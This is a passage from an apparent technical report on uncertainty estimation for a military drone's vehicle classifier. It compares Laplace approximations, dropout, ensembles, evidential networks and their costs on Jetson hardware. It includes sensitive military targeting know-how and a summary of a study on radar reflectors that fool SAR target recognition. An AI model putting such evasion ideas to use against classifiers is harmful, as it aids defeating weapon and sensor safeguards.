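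The evidence for its uncertainty estimates is mixed. On unfamiliar images, entropy rose by a larger factor than with the rival methods, but such a ratio can be large because the starting value is small. On all ten numerical prediction tasks, the method did worse than deep ensembles on log-likelihood, a score that penalizes confident errors. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to training for accuracy rather than log-likelihood.

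Early-exit ensembles attach small classifiers part of the way through the backbone, for example after one third and two thirds of the layers. A single pass then gives three sets of scores to average. All exits share the early layers, so an error there affects all of them, and the first exit uses only simple features.

The members of a last-layer ensemble share the whole backbone, but each has its own final layer. With ordinary training, these layers tend to produce similar predictions, so the repulsive version that Klein examines adds a training term that makes their predictions differ on images unlike the training data. On a set of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, its calibration error was 1.0%, compared with 5.0% for an ensemble of five full networks. The result depends on which images are used for the added term. For the drone, these might be images of farm machinery and civilian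 cranes, and the method could still miss objects that resemble neither.

The last approach replaces dropout's repeated sampling with a calculation. If dropout keeps each unit with probability q and divides the kept values by q, a unit with value a has mean a and variance a²(1 − q)/q. To get the mean of a weighted sum, the device multiplies each unit's mean by its weight and adds the results. For the variance, it does the same with the units' variances and the squared weights. With q = 0.8, unit values of 2 and 1, and weights of 3 and −1, the sum has mean 5 and variance 9.25. The device carries both numbers through every layer, approximating at the non-linear steps, and gets a mean and variance for each logit in one pass.

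The rule for variances assumes that the units vary independently, which is false in deeper layers, where many units depend on the same dropped ones. Klein uses a related calculation for Bayesian networks with bell-shaped weight distributions. Both calculations can at best match the result of unlimited sampling, so one-pass dropout still understates epistemic uncertainty.

### A Bayesian network against altered radar targets

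One of the few military tests of these methods concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, tested them on MSTAR. This public dataset covers 10 classes of army vehicle, with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. The paper studied an attack that places one, two or three small radar reflectors on a vehicle so that the classifier mislabels it. An enemy could do this without access to the radar. On one of the three network designs, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 47.7% with one reflector and to 8.0% with three.

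Their defence was to train a Bayesian version of each network by variational inference and raise an alarm when the mutual information exceeded a threshold. For each attack, they took 500 ordinary test images and 500 altered ones, and used 50 of each to choose the threshold. Across the networks and attacks, the method caught 66% to 86% of altered images when it also flagged 10% of ordinary ones, and 81% to 92% when it flagged 20%. Even a method that understates epistemic uncertainty can be a useful alarm, because it only has to give higher values for altered images than for ordinary ones.

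Those rates would look worse in the field, where altered targets may be rare. If 10 images in 1,000 were altered, the best result at the 20% setting would catch about 9 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Choosing the threshold with examples of the attack under test also favoured the defender. The sample of 50 ordinary images is also small, so a threshold that flags 5 of them could have an actual false alarm rate several points above or below 10%.

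The larger gap is that the attack was designed to fool the classifier, not the alarm. An enemy who knew about the alarm could look for reflector positions that make all the sampled networks agree on the same wrong label, which Ye and colleagues did not test. They also did not report the number of passes or compare their method with an ensemble or plain softmax confidence, so it is unclear whether the Bayesian network was worth the extra computation.

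### Turning an average into a guarantee

None of these methods bounds the error rate from a finite amount of data, so the developers still have to test the finished system on fresh labelled images or set a conformal threshold. They can set the threshold using the averaged softmax score as the conformity score, which measures how well a label fits an image.

A conformal threshold is valid only for the procedure used to calibrate it, including the number of passes. If the drone's software cuts eight dropout passes to four when the module overheats, the scores become noisier and the guarantee no longer holds with the old threshold. The developers would need a separate threshold for each number of passes. They could also fix the random dropout masks before calibration, so that a tester who runs the same crop twice gets the same prediction set.

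## Adding Bayesian uncertainty to a network that is already trained

Programmes often have to use a network they cannot change. The supplier may have sold only the finished network, engineers may have compiled it for one chip, or an authority may have approved that exact version. These programmes cannot train an ensemble, and thirty dropout passes would be too slow for the example drone. The remaining options keep the backbone's weights fixed and work on the values it produces.

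### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs the least access. Developers run labelled held-out images through the network and choose the temperature T that minimises

−[ln p₁(T) + ln p₂(T) + … + ln pₙ(T)]

where pᵢ(T) is the softmax score of image i's true class after dividing all the logits by T. A few hundred images are usually enough, because there is only one number to fit. The method works even if the supplier's software outputs only softmax scores, since their logarithms equal the logits apart from a constant, which the softmax ignores.

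Every crop gets the same T, whereas last-layer Laplace in effect gives each crop its own temperature.

### Last-layer Laplace, step by step

The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the most probable values and estimates how far each weight could move before the training loss rose noticeably. If the loss rises steeply as a weight moves, the data determine that weight well. The last-layer version does this only for the weights that turn features into logits.

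Developers first run the training images through the backbone once and record the features φₙ and softmax scores pₙ of each image n. They then compute the curvature of the loss, which is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights:

H = Σₙ (diag(pₙ) − pₙpₙᵀ) ⊗ φₙφₙᵀ + λI

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The prior precision λ expresses the assumption that, before training, each weight was probably close to zero, with variance 1/λ. The formula does not use labels, so unlabelled training images are enough for this step.

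Inverting the curvature gives a covariance matrix, Σ = H⁻¹. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with the trained weights as its mean and Σ as its covariance. At run time the logit for class j is a weighted sum of the crop's features φ, so uncertainty in the weights gives it a variance:

vⱼ = φᵀ Σⱼ φ

where Σⱼ is the block of Σ that belongs to class j. Finally, the device shrinks each logit before applying the softmax:

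zⱼ → zⱼ / √(1 + πvⱼ/8)

The probit correction approximates the average score over all plausible weights without sampling. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, for which the average has an exact formula. The constant π/8 makes the two curves equally steep at zero.

With two classes, such as "tank" and "not tank", the network outputs a single logit, and a logit of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. If the logit's variance is 20, dividing it by √(1 + 7.85), or 2.98, lowers it to 1.34 and the confidence to about 79%.

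A simplified case shows where such a variance comes from. With two classes, each training image adds p(1 − p)φ² to the curvature for a weight. Suppose p(1 − p) is 0.05, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, λ is 1, and two features never occur together. One feature has the value 1 in 10,000 training images, so its curvature is 501. The other has the value 1 in only five images, so its curvature is 1.25. If one new crop has the value 5 for the common feature and another has the value 5 for the rare feature, the variances of their logits are 25/501, or 0.05, and 25/1.25, or 20. If both crops had a logit of 4, the first would now get a confidence of 98.1% and the second 79%.

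In the drone's eight-class example, a variance of 20 on every logit lowers the score for tank from 0.92 to 0.40. This is the same as applying a temperature of 2.98 to that crop alone.

When the variances differ between classes, the correction can change which class comes first. For example, a logit of 5 with variance 20 shrinks to 1.68, while a logit of 2 with variance 1 shrinks to 1.69 and moves ahead. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that this can't happen with two classes. For an approved network with eight classes, it seems safest to take the label from the original logits and use the corrected scores only for the confidence in that label.

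### Memory and speed

With 512 features and 8 classes, the last layer has 4,096 weights, so the full covariance has 4,096² entries and takes about 67 MB as 32-bit numbers. A Kronecker-factored version assumes that the features and outputs vary independently, and replaces the sum in H with one 512 × 512 matrix for the features and one 8 × 8 matrix for the outputs. The two matrices together take about 1 MB.

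In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) recommend the Kronecker-factored version as the default. On a small image network, it increased storage from 11 MB to 12 MB, compared with 55 MB for an ensemble of five. They advise against keeping only the diagonal of the covariance because it performed significantly worse in their comparison, although it would take just 16 KB, an attractive size for a microcontroller.

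The Kronecker version may also be worse at flagging unfamiliar images. In one of their tests, which applied Laplace to all the weights of a small network, the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one was 0.876 with the full matrix, 0.836 with Kronecker factors and 0.832 with the diagonal. Developers can avoid any such loss on the drone because the probit correction uses only the eight blocks Σⱼ. They can invert the full matrix on a workstation and load just those blocks, which take 8.4 MB.

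The method adds little arithmetic, since eight blocks need about two million multiplications per crop, compared with billions in a backbone such as ViT-Base. When Kristiadi and colleagues timed it on CIFAR-10, fitting took 23 seconds and classifying the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Classifying the same images with Kronecker-factored Laplace applied to every layer took 151 seconds. Developers can use the PyTorch library released by Daxberger and colleagues or the JAX library described in *laplax* (2025).

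### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision, λ, matters most for inputs with rare features, which are the ones that cause concern. In the two-feature example, raising λ from 1 to 100 leaves the crop with the rare feature at 97.8%, almost the same as with no correction. Lowering λ to 0.01 reduces it to 66%. The crop with the common feature stays at about 98% in both cases, because 10,000 images outweigh any of these priors. The developers' choice of λ therefore largely determines how much doubt the method reports about a rare feature.

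One way to choose λ is to maximise the scores of the true classes on held-out images, as in temperature scaling. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this inadequate, because such images all resemble the training data. They add a second term that rewards high entropy on unfamiliar images, for which they used random noise. Photographs of harvesters and cranes would probably be more useful for the drone. A third option, and the default in Daxberger and colleagues' library, needs no held-out images. It maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

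ln Z ≈ −L + ½ ln det Σ + constant

where L is the training loss including the prior's penalty on large weights. The estimate still depends on a Gaussian fitting the posterior, so developers should check the result on real images.

A bad choice of λ is fairly easy to spot by testing on noise and on ordinary images. If λ is too high, the corrected scores barely differ from the original ones, even on noise. If it is too low, confidence on ordinary images falls well below accuracy. The drone might report tanks with 70% confidence when 95% of those labels are right. Real crops mix common and rare features, so a weak prior affects them too.

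### What the theory proves

Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space. Multiplying all the pixel values by an ever larger number eventually makes the logits grow in proportion, and the softmax confidence of a plain network approaches 100%.

With last-layer Laplace, the standard deviation of the logit grows in proportion as well, so the corrected logit levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for a two-class ReLU network, the confidence in this limit is at most

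σ(‖w‖ / √(πs/8))

where σ is the logistic function, ‖w‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and s is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. That eigenvalue is the variance in the direction that the training data determine best. If all the features in the simplified example grow without limit, confidence in the rare-feature crop levels off at 81%. For the common-feature crop the limit is indistinguishable from 100%, because s is only about 0.002. The theorem keeps confidence below certainty, but not necessarily by a useful margin.

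Most of the experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise images scaled by a factor of 2,000 was 98.7% for the plain network, 98.4% after temperature scaling and 17.4% with last-layer Laplace. On handwritten digits, though, confidence with last-layer Laplace remained at 99.9%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because it does not cover networks with more than two classes. It also excludes ViT-Base, whose attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear.

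A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. Far from the data, the standard deviation therefore outgrows the logit, and confidence falls to chance level. The term can be added to an already trained Bayesian ReLU network with little extra computation.

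Either proof has limited practical value for a drone. A camera produces pixel values in a fixed range, so no image of an enemy vehicle can be 2,000 times brighter than the training data. The unfamiliar inputs that matter are ordinary photographs of unexpected objects.

### What last-layer Laplace cannot detect

The variance depends on the crop only through its features. If a harvester's unloading pipe and wheels produce nearly the same 512 numbers as a tank's barrel and tracks, the harvester gets nearly the same logits and variance as the tank, whatever the value of λ. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a basic limitation, since the method ignores uncertainty in the feature representation. Developers can check for the problem before deployment by running photographs of likely confusers through the backbone and comparing their variances with those of real tanks.

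Benchmarks suggest that the limitation matters. Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar photographs:

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Separation from familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, full matrix | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

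The full-matrix version had the lowest confidence on unfamiliar images, but it was hardly better at separating them from familiar ones because it mostly lowered confidence on both. This is an improvement if someone reads the number as a probability, but a drone that sends its most doubtful crops to an analyst would select almost the same crops as before. The ensemble lowered confidence less but was better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

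Temperature scaling comes close to last-layer Laplace on this measure too. In Kristiadi and colleagues' test on photographs of house numbers, the separation was 0.958 for the plain network, 0.961 with temperature scaling and 0.964 with last-layer Laplace. Daxberger and colleagues also tested realistic shifts, including satellite images of 62 types of building and land use taken in other regions and years. Across these shifts, last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the plain networks, but only competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles.

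### Feature-density scores

A feature-density score measures whether a crop's features lie near those of any known class. For each class c, developers compute the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of the training features. The device then calculates the squared distance

d² = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

and the corresponding Gaussian density, and adds up the densities for all classes, weighted by how common each class is. A low total suggests an unfamiliar object.

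The feature density can reveal unusual combinations of features that last-layer Laplace overlooks. For example, a crop might combine a long barrel with a row of bus windows. Both features are common in the training images, so their weights are well determined and the Laplace variance is low, which gives the operator no warning. No class has both features, so the density is also low, and this can provide the warning the operator needs. However, a density is not a probability of error, and developers still have to choose a threshold for the alarm.

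Density scores, like Laplace, fail if the backbone gives a harvester the same features as a tank. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a well-known version, therefore uses spectral normalisation during training, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and helps keep different inputs apart in the feature space. SNGP combines the same constraint with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training examples. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but it requires retraining the whole network. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Postels and colleagues, which found that such methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices. A density score fitted to a bought network has to use the features that the supplier's training produced.

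### Gaussian processes inside the network

Another approach moves the uncertainty from the weights to the values inside the network. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, attached a Gaussian process to each unit in the first layer. Its mean equals the unit's original output, so the network's logits stay the same. Its variance is close to zero near values that occurred in training and rises with distance. With a single stored example at distance d, the variance is roughly

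c²[1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)]

where c² is the maximum variance and ℓ sets the distance scale. At a distance of ℓ it reaches 63% of the maximum, and at 2ℓ it reaches 98%. The device carries the variance forward to the logits with the same kind of rules as one-pass dropout. The 2025 version covered only numerical predictions and was expensive at run time.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, by Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), extends the method, called GAPA, to classification. It condenses the stored training values into a smaller set and uses only the 50 nearest for each new input. The final step is the probit correction again. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, a common image network, and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the results were:

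| Method | Log loss on familiar images (lower is better) | Separation of house numbers | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.252 | 0.924 | 0.95 s |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 0.202 | 0.933 | 2.18 s |
| SNGP | 0.229 | 0.940 | 3.01 s |
| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.953 | 3.30 s |

GAPA separated the house numbers best, while last-layer Laplace gave better probabilities on familiar images. GAPA took about 3.5 times as long as the plain network. If that ratio held on the drone, a 12 ms pass would become 42 ms and miss the 33 ms deadline. The ratio may well differ for a larger network on a Jetson, so it needs measuring. Last-layer Laplace was slower here than in the earlier timings, which suggests that speed depends a good deal on the implementation.

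Density scores gave uneven results in the same work. With small networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, DDU's epistemic score reached 0.983 in separating the two datasets, compared with 0.821 for the plain network, 0.717 for last-layer Laplace and 0.993 for GAPA. With the datasets swapped, DDU scored 0.919, no better than the plain network, while GAPA scored 0.976. GAPA's developers ran these comparisons, so an independent test on vehicle images would be more convincing.

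Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance at recognising text from a different source when applied to a language model. The estimated curvature was close to zero. In that case, Σ depends only on the prior, and the variance measures only how large the features are. A developer can check for this by comparing H with and without the λI term.

### Variational last layers

A variational last layer learns its Gaussian during training instead of calculating it afterwards. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) reports that this improved accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs over its baselines. The method needs one pass, and its computational complexity grows with the square of the number of features.

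Each class has its own mean weights and covariance. The implementation in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, computes a Gaussian over the logits in one pass, draws 100 sets of logits and averages their softmax scores. For the drone, each draw is only 8 numbers, so the backbone still takes most of the time.

The new layer replaces the old one, so labels can change even if developers freeze the backbone. An approved network would probably need approval again. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that such a layer can express uncertainty only around class boundaries that are linear in the learned features. The paper proposes a competing method, but the criticism follows from the layer's design and applies equally to last-layer Laplace.

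### What each method needs

The storage figures below assume 512 features, 8 classes and 32-bit numbers.

| Method | Data for fitting | Retraining | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled held-out images | None | One number |
| Last-layer Laplace | Training images, plus labels to tune the prior | None | 1 MB with Kronecker factors, 8.4 MB with one block per class |
| Feature density | Labelled training images | None, but special training helps | 8.4 MB |
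| GAPA | Training images without labels | None | 20 MB for 10,000 stored points in one layer |
| Variational last layer | Labelled training images | At least the last layer | 8.4 MB, or 16 KB with diagonal covariances |

If a supplier refuses to release its training images, it could still compute the matrices needed for last-layer Laplace and density scores and deliver only those. A contract can require this. If the buyer uses its own images instead, the variance reflects the features those images cover, which may differ from what the network learned in training.

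Every method in the table except temperature scaling also needs values from inside the network. Compiled software may not output them, and adding an output means recompiling the network. Recompiling leaves the weights unchanged, but the programme should ask whether the approval still applies.

Like the averaging methods, these Bayesian methods offer only what Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls "empirical reliability", so a guarantee has to come from another method. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses last-layer variance inside a conformal method for numerical predictions. If the drone's developers add a conformal threshold, they will have to divide their 1,000 labelled images, perhaps using 200 to choose the temperature or prior precision and 800 to set the threshold. Using the same images for both would break the exchangeability between calibration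 and test examples.

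## Evidential networks and what their single-pass uncertainty means

An evidential network needs only one forward pass, but it must learn to estimate its uncertainty during training, so the method is an option for programmes that train their own networks and for vendors who sell finished ones. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the best-known version, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. Defence developers are still drawn to the single pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) uses the method to detect drones and describes its output as "calibrated uncertainty". Several research groups dispute such descriptions.

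### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

Instead of a single set of class probabilities, an evidential classifier outputs a distribution over all the possible sets. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α for each of the K classes and this density:

D(p) ∝ p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

If every parameter is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely. Larger parameters concentrate the distribution around one set.

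To get the parameters, developers replace the softmax with a function that cannot go below zero, such as a ReLU. Its outputs e₁ to e_K are the evidence for each class, and the rest is arithmetic:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

pₖ = αₖ / S

u = K / S

Here pₖ is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution and serves as the class probability. The reported uncertainty is u, which some papers, including *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), call vacuity. Evidence works like a count of past observations, so 40 units for tank would mean that the network had in effect seen 40 similar objects and all of them were tanks. For the drone's 8 classes:

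| Evidence | S | Probability of tank | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for tank | 48 | 0.854 | 0.167 |
| 20 for tank, 20 for fuel truck | 48 | 0.438 | 0.167 |
| 4 for tank | 12 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| None | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The two middle rows show the appeal of the method. Tank gets a similar probability in both, but the network has plenty of conflicting evidence in one and hardly any evidence in the other. However, when only one class has evidence, u gives no information beyond that class's probability p, because with 8 classes p is always 1 − 0.875u.

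### How training sets the evidence

Sensoy and colleagues train the network to minimise the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution. For one image this is

L = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the class probabilities and the second is the variance of the distribution. For an image of a tank, 40 units of evidence for tank give a loss of 0.03, no evidence gives 0.97, and 40 units for fuel truck give 1.70. Admitting ignorance therefore costs less than a confident mistake.

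This loss can still leave some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle in a handwritten digit, which usually indicates a zero but also occurs in some sixes. If the training set has few such sixes, the network may keep treating the circle as evidence for zero. They therefore add a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the predicted Dirichlet and the uniform one. They remove the evidence for the true class before computing the divergence, so the penalty applies only to misleading evidence. For the tank image with 40 units of evidence for fuel truck, the divergence is 11.6, far more than the 1.70 from the squared error. They raise λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, because a full penalty from the start could lead the network to give no evidence for images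 it would otherwise have learned to classify.

A related problem is that the network learns nothing from an image if all eight inputs to the ReLU are negative, because a small change in the weights then leaves the evidence at zero. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called RED that counters this by rewarding evidence for the correct class.

The original tests used small networks and small images. One network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, and another was trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on images from the other five. In both cases, the evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly across the classes for unfamiliar images than dropout, a deep ensemble or variational Bayesian networks did. Its accuracy on the five familiar CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, against 79% for the ensemble and 84% for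 dropout. A network that spread its probabilities evenly for every image would also do well on the unfamiliar ones, so the more useful result is that accuracy rose when the evidential network left its most uncertain images unclassified.

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, are trained directly on the Dirichlet parameters they should output. For a familiar image, the target has a very large parameter for the true class, and for an unfamiliar one, every parameter is one. Developers have to supply the unfamiliar images. Posterior networks avoid this by estimating how densely the training features of each class lie around the input and using that density to scale the evidence. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that neither supplying unfamiliar images nor estimating density had a clear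 advantage on real images. The results with supplied images depended heavily on the network design, and the density models could fail even with a moderate number of features.

### Why the figure may not measure missing knowledge

The main criticism of evidential networks is that training data cannot correct the Dirichlet they predict. Each crop has a single label. Labels from many similar crops can show that, say, 70% of blurred shapes of a certain kind are fuel trucks, so the data can correct a wrong class probability. Correcting a Dirichlet in the same way would take a sample of different probabilities for that kind of crop, and no such sample can exist because there is only one true probability, 70%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, conclude that there is no true second-order distribution for the network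 to learn.

Something other than the labels must therefore determine how wide the Dirichlet is. Without a penalty, the loss determines the width. Its variance term shrinks whenever S grows and the class probabilities stay the same, so the loss is lowest with unlimited evidence and zero uncertainty, whether the network has trained on ten images or 100,000.

A penalty on all the evidence prevents the collapse, but its weight then decides the answer. Shen and colleagues worked out the optimum for a family of losses that use logarithms instead of squared errors:

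αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ, and so S = K + 1/λ

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k. With 8 classes, λ = 0.1 gives a reported uncertainty of 0.44 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.07. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. Neither does anything about the image except its class probabilities, so at the optimum a clear tank and a truck in dust get the same S. K/S then cannot pick out the difficult crops among familiar ones, although the class probabilities still can.

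This formula does not cover the 2018 loss, which has no such simple solution. Its penalty does not apply to evidence for the true class, so the loss for an unambiguous image keeps falling as that evidence grows. The final total probably depends a good deal on when training stops, and is no better as a measure of the network's knowledge.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow, so an estimate that stays the same cannot be measuring it. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on larger and larger samples of real data and found that accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

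An earlier simulation by Bengs and colleagues had more mixed results. They fitted second-order distributions to tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy, which could be at most 9.97. With λ = 1, it fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, so the uncertainty did shrink. These numbers are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, whereas evidential training applies it to every image, so the penalty grows with the data. The entropy still depended heavily on λ. After 1,000 tosses, it was 0 with λ = 0.00001 and 8.2 with λ = 10. Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the three proofs in the Bengs paper. One of those two results therefore fails, but Shen and colleagues' own theorem gives a stronger version of the other.

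In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks directly with a reference for how uncertain a network should be. They obtained the reference by training an ordinary network on 100 simulated datasets and measuring the spread of its predictions. The evidential distributions were far from this reference at every penalty weight they tried, both where there were training data and where there were none. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training images, which seems to be the fairest short description of what λ does.

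### Using the score to rank images

Defenders reply that many uses need only a ranking. The drone can send its most doubtful crops to an analyst if it ranks them correctly, even if 0.167 means nothing by itself. The critics largely accept this. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs takes only relative scores, and Shen and colleagues consider evidential networks usable for that purpose. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on search results, adopts the method as a heuristic on similar grounds. Liu and colleagues give K/S a Bayesian interpretation. They show that when S is large, the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is about (K − 1)/(2S), so both scores produce the same order. They concede that neither score falls to zero with unlimited data.

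Recent comparisons on larger images cast doubt on the quality of the ranking. The benchmark in *probly* tested two evidential methods on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 network. When the networks could decline their most uncertain images, both methods did consistently worse than a plain network. They were also among the worst at telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both this benchmark and the 2022 and 2024 critiques by Bengs, Jürgens and their colleagues, so results from other groups carry extra weight. In segmentation tests by Landgraf and colleagues, the evidential version came last on every measure on ordinary street scenes. They had to give it a separate output head because accuracy dropped drastically with a shared one.

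Results from robotics are more encouraging for the uncertainty ranking, but not for the raw values. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses laser scans to guide a robot up and down stairs. The system predicts positions instead of classes, so it uses the regression version of the method, chosen because ensembles would respond too slowly. The predicted regions contained the true position about as often as they should on the training data but too rarely on test data, so the predictions were overconfident in new surroundings.

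To address this, Dong and colleagues added simulated scans from positions slightly off the demonstrated path and used held-out data to rescale the regions without changing their ranking. In real-world tests, the complete system had a higher success rate and better coverage than the methods it was compared with. The rescaling assumes that errors in use are about as large as errors on the held-out data, which may not hold on an unfamiliar staircase. *Invascal* (2026) also treats the strength of evidence as needing its own calibration. It splits a laser-scan classifier's output into a preference between classes and a strength of evidence, and trains the strength with a separate objective.

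Distillation addresses this criticism by basing the Dirichlet on real disagreement between networks. Developers train several networks, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, distilled networks were better than the other evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong labels, especially with 100 classes. When the original networks had trained on different random subsets of the data, the distilled uncertainty also fell as the amount of data grew. The extra computation runs on a workstation, and the drone still runs one pass. This looks like the most promising version for small hardware, but developers would need to check that the distilled network still reproduces the spread for objects missing from the training images.

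### What to ask a vendor

A buyer should first ask which formula produces the "confidence" on the screen. If it is 1 − K/S, the crop with 20 units of evidence for tank and 20 for fuel truck gets a confidence of 0.83, even though the network's probability for tank is only 0.44. An operator who reads the display as "83% likely to be a tank" would be assuming nearly double the network's probability.

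If the vendor says the number is a probability, the buyer should ask how well calibrated it is on images collected with the intended camera after the vendor fixed λ. The test should use the compressed network that will run on the device.

The vendor needs different evidence to support a claim that the output separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to poor images. The vendor could retrain the network once with half the training data and once with a tenth of the penalty weight λ. If the reported uncertainty hardly changes in the first case but changes several-fold in the second, it mostly reflects the vendor's choice of λ.

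The buyer should also ask for a plain network with the same backbone and temperature scaling, tested on the same images. Two useful comparisons are the error rate after each network rejects its 10% most doubtful crops, and how well each separates harvesters and cranes from the 8 vehicle classes. If the evidential network does no better on either, there is little reason to buy it. If it ranks crops better but its numbers fail the calibration test, the buyer can still use them as scores and set the threshold with a conformal method on the drone's own calibration images.

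## What the methods cost when measured on small devices

Multiplying the number of passes by the time for one pass, as in the drone's compute budget, only estimates the total running time. Tests on real devices mostly support this estimate, but also show that ensembles can exceed the available memory before they exceed the time limit. The Jetson tests date from 2021 and 2022 and used the TX2 and the Nano, which NVIDIA launched in 2017 and 2019. None of the tests described here used an Orin, so the ratios between methods are more useful to the drone's developers than the times in milliseconds.

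### Jetson modules

In *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021), Qendro, Ramos and colleagues tested one-pass dropout on a five-layer network that classified motion-sensor readings and spoken words. On the TX2 and the Nano, the method took 9 to 19 ms per input, at most 20% longer than the plain network, and needed at most 5% more memory. Ordinary dropout with up to 30 passes took up to 28 times as long as the one-pass method, and ensembles of three to ten networks took two to eight times as long. Energy use followed the same pattern. Ensembles of more than about five networks made the 4 GB Nano swap data heavily between memory and storage. The timings exclude loading the networks, which favours ensembles too large to stay in memory.

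An overhead of 20% is surprisingly low, because computing a variance as well as a mean roughly doubles the multiplications in each layer. Perhaps fixed software delays took up most of the time, or the small network left much of the processor idle. On the drone's larger network the overhead could be closer to 100%, so a pass on one crop might take from 14 to 24 ms, which would still fit in the 33 ms frame.

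The accuracy results also need caution. On one set of motion data, the one-pass method reached 94.8%, compared with 91.5% for the plain network and 92.6% for 30 dropout passes. An approximation to dropout should not beat dropout by 2.2 points. The gap may arise because the one-pass method also treats the input as uncertain, based on the spread of the training data, while ordinary dropout does not.

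Vadera, Li and colleagues, in *URSABench* (2022), ran much larger networks on the TX2, compiled with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks. Their table gives no unit for latency, but the values only make sense as seconds. On ImageNet, a plain ResNet-50 took 14 ms and dropout took 76 ms. A Bayesian method that saves several sets of weights during training took 85 ms with six sets. Six separate passes would take 84 ms, so running the six networks together saved no time. Running 12 copies of a wider network together also saved almost no time, taking 154 ms when a single copy took 13 ms. If an Orin behaves the same way, the drone's limit is two passes.

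The TX2's 8 GB of memory could hold only 12 of the 50 sampled versions of the wider network, WideResNet-28-10. Each version has about 36 million weights, so at four bytes per weight, 12 of them take up less than 2 GB. Intermediate results, TensorRT and the operating system presumably used the rest. A programme should therefore check that the whole ensemble fits by loading it on the device, rather than relying on an estimate from file sizes.

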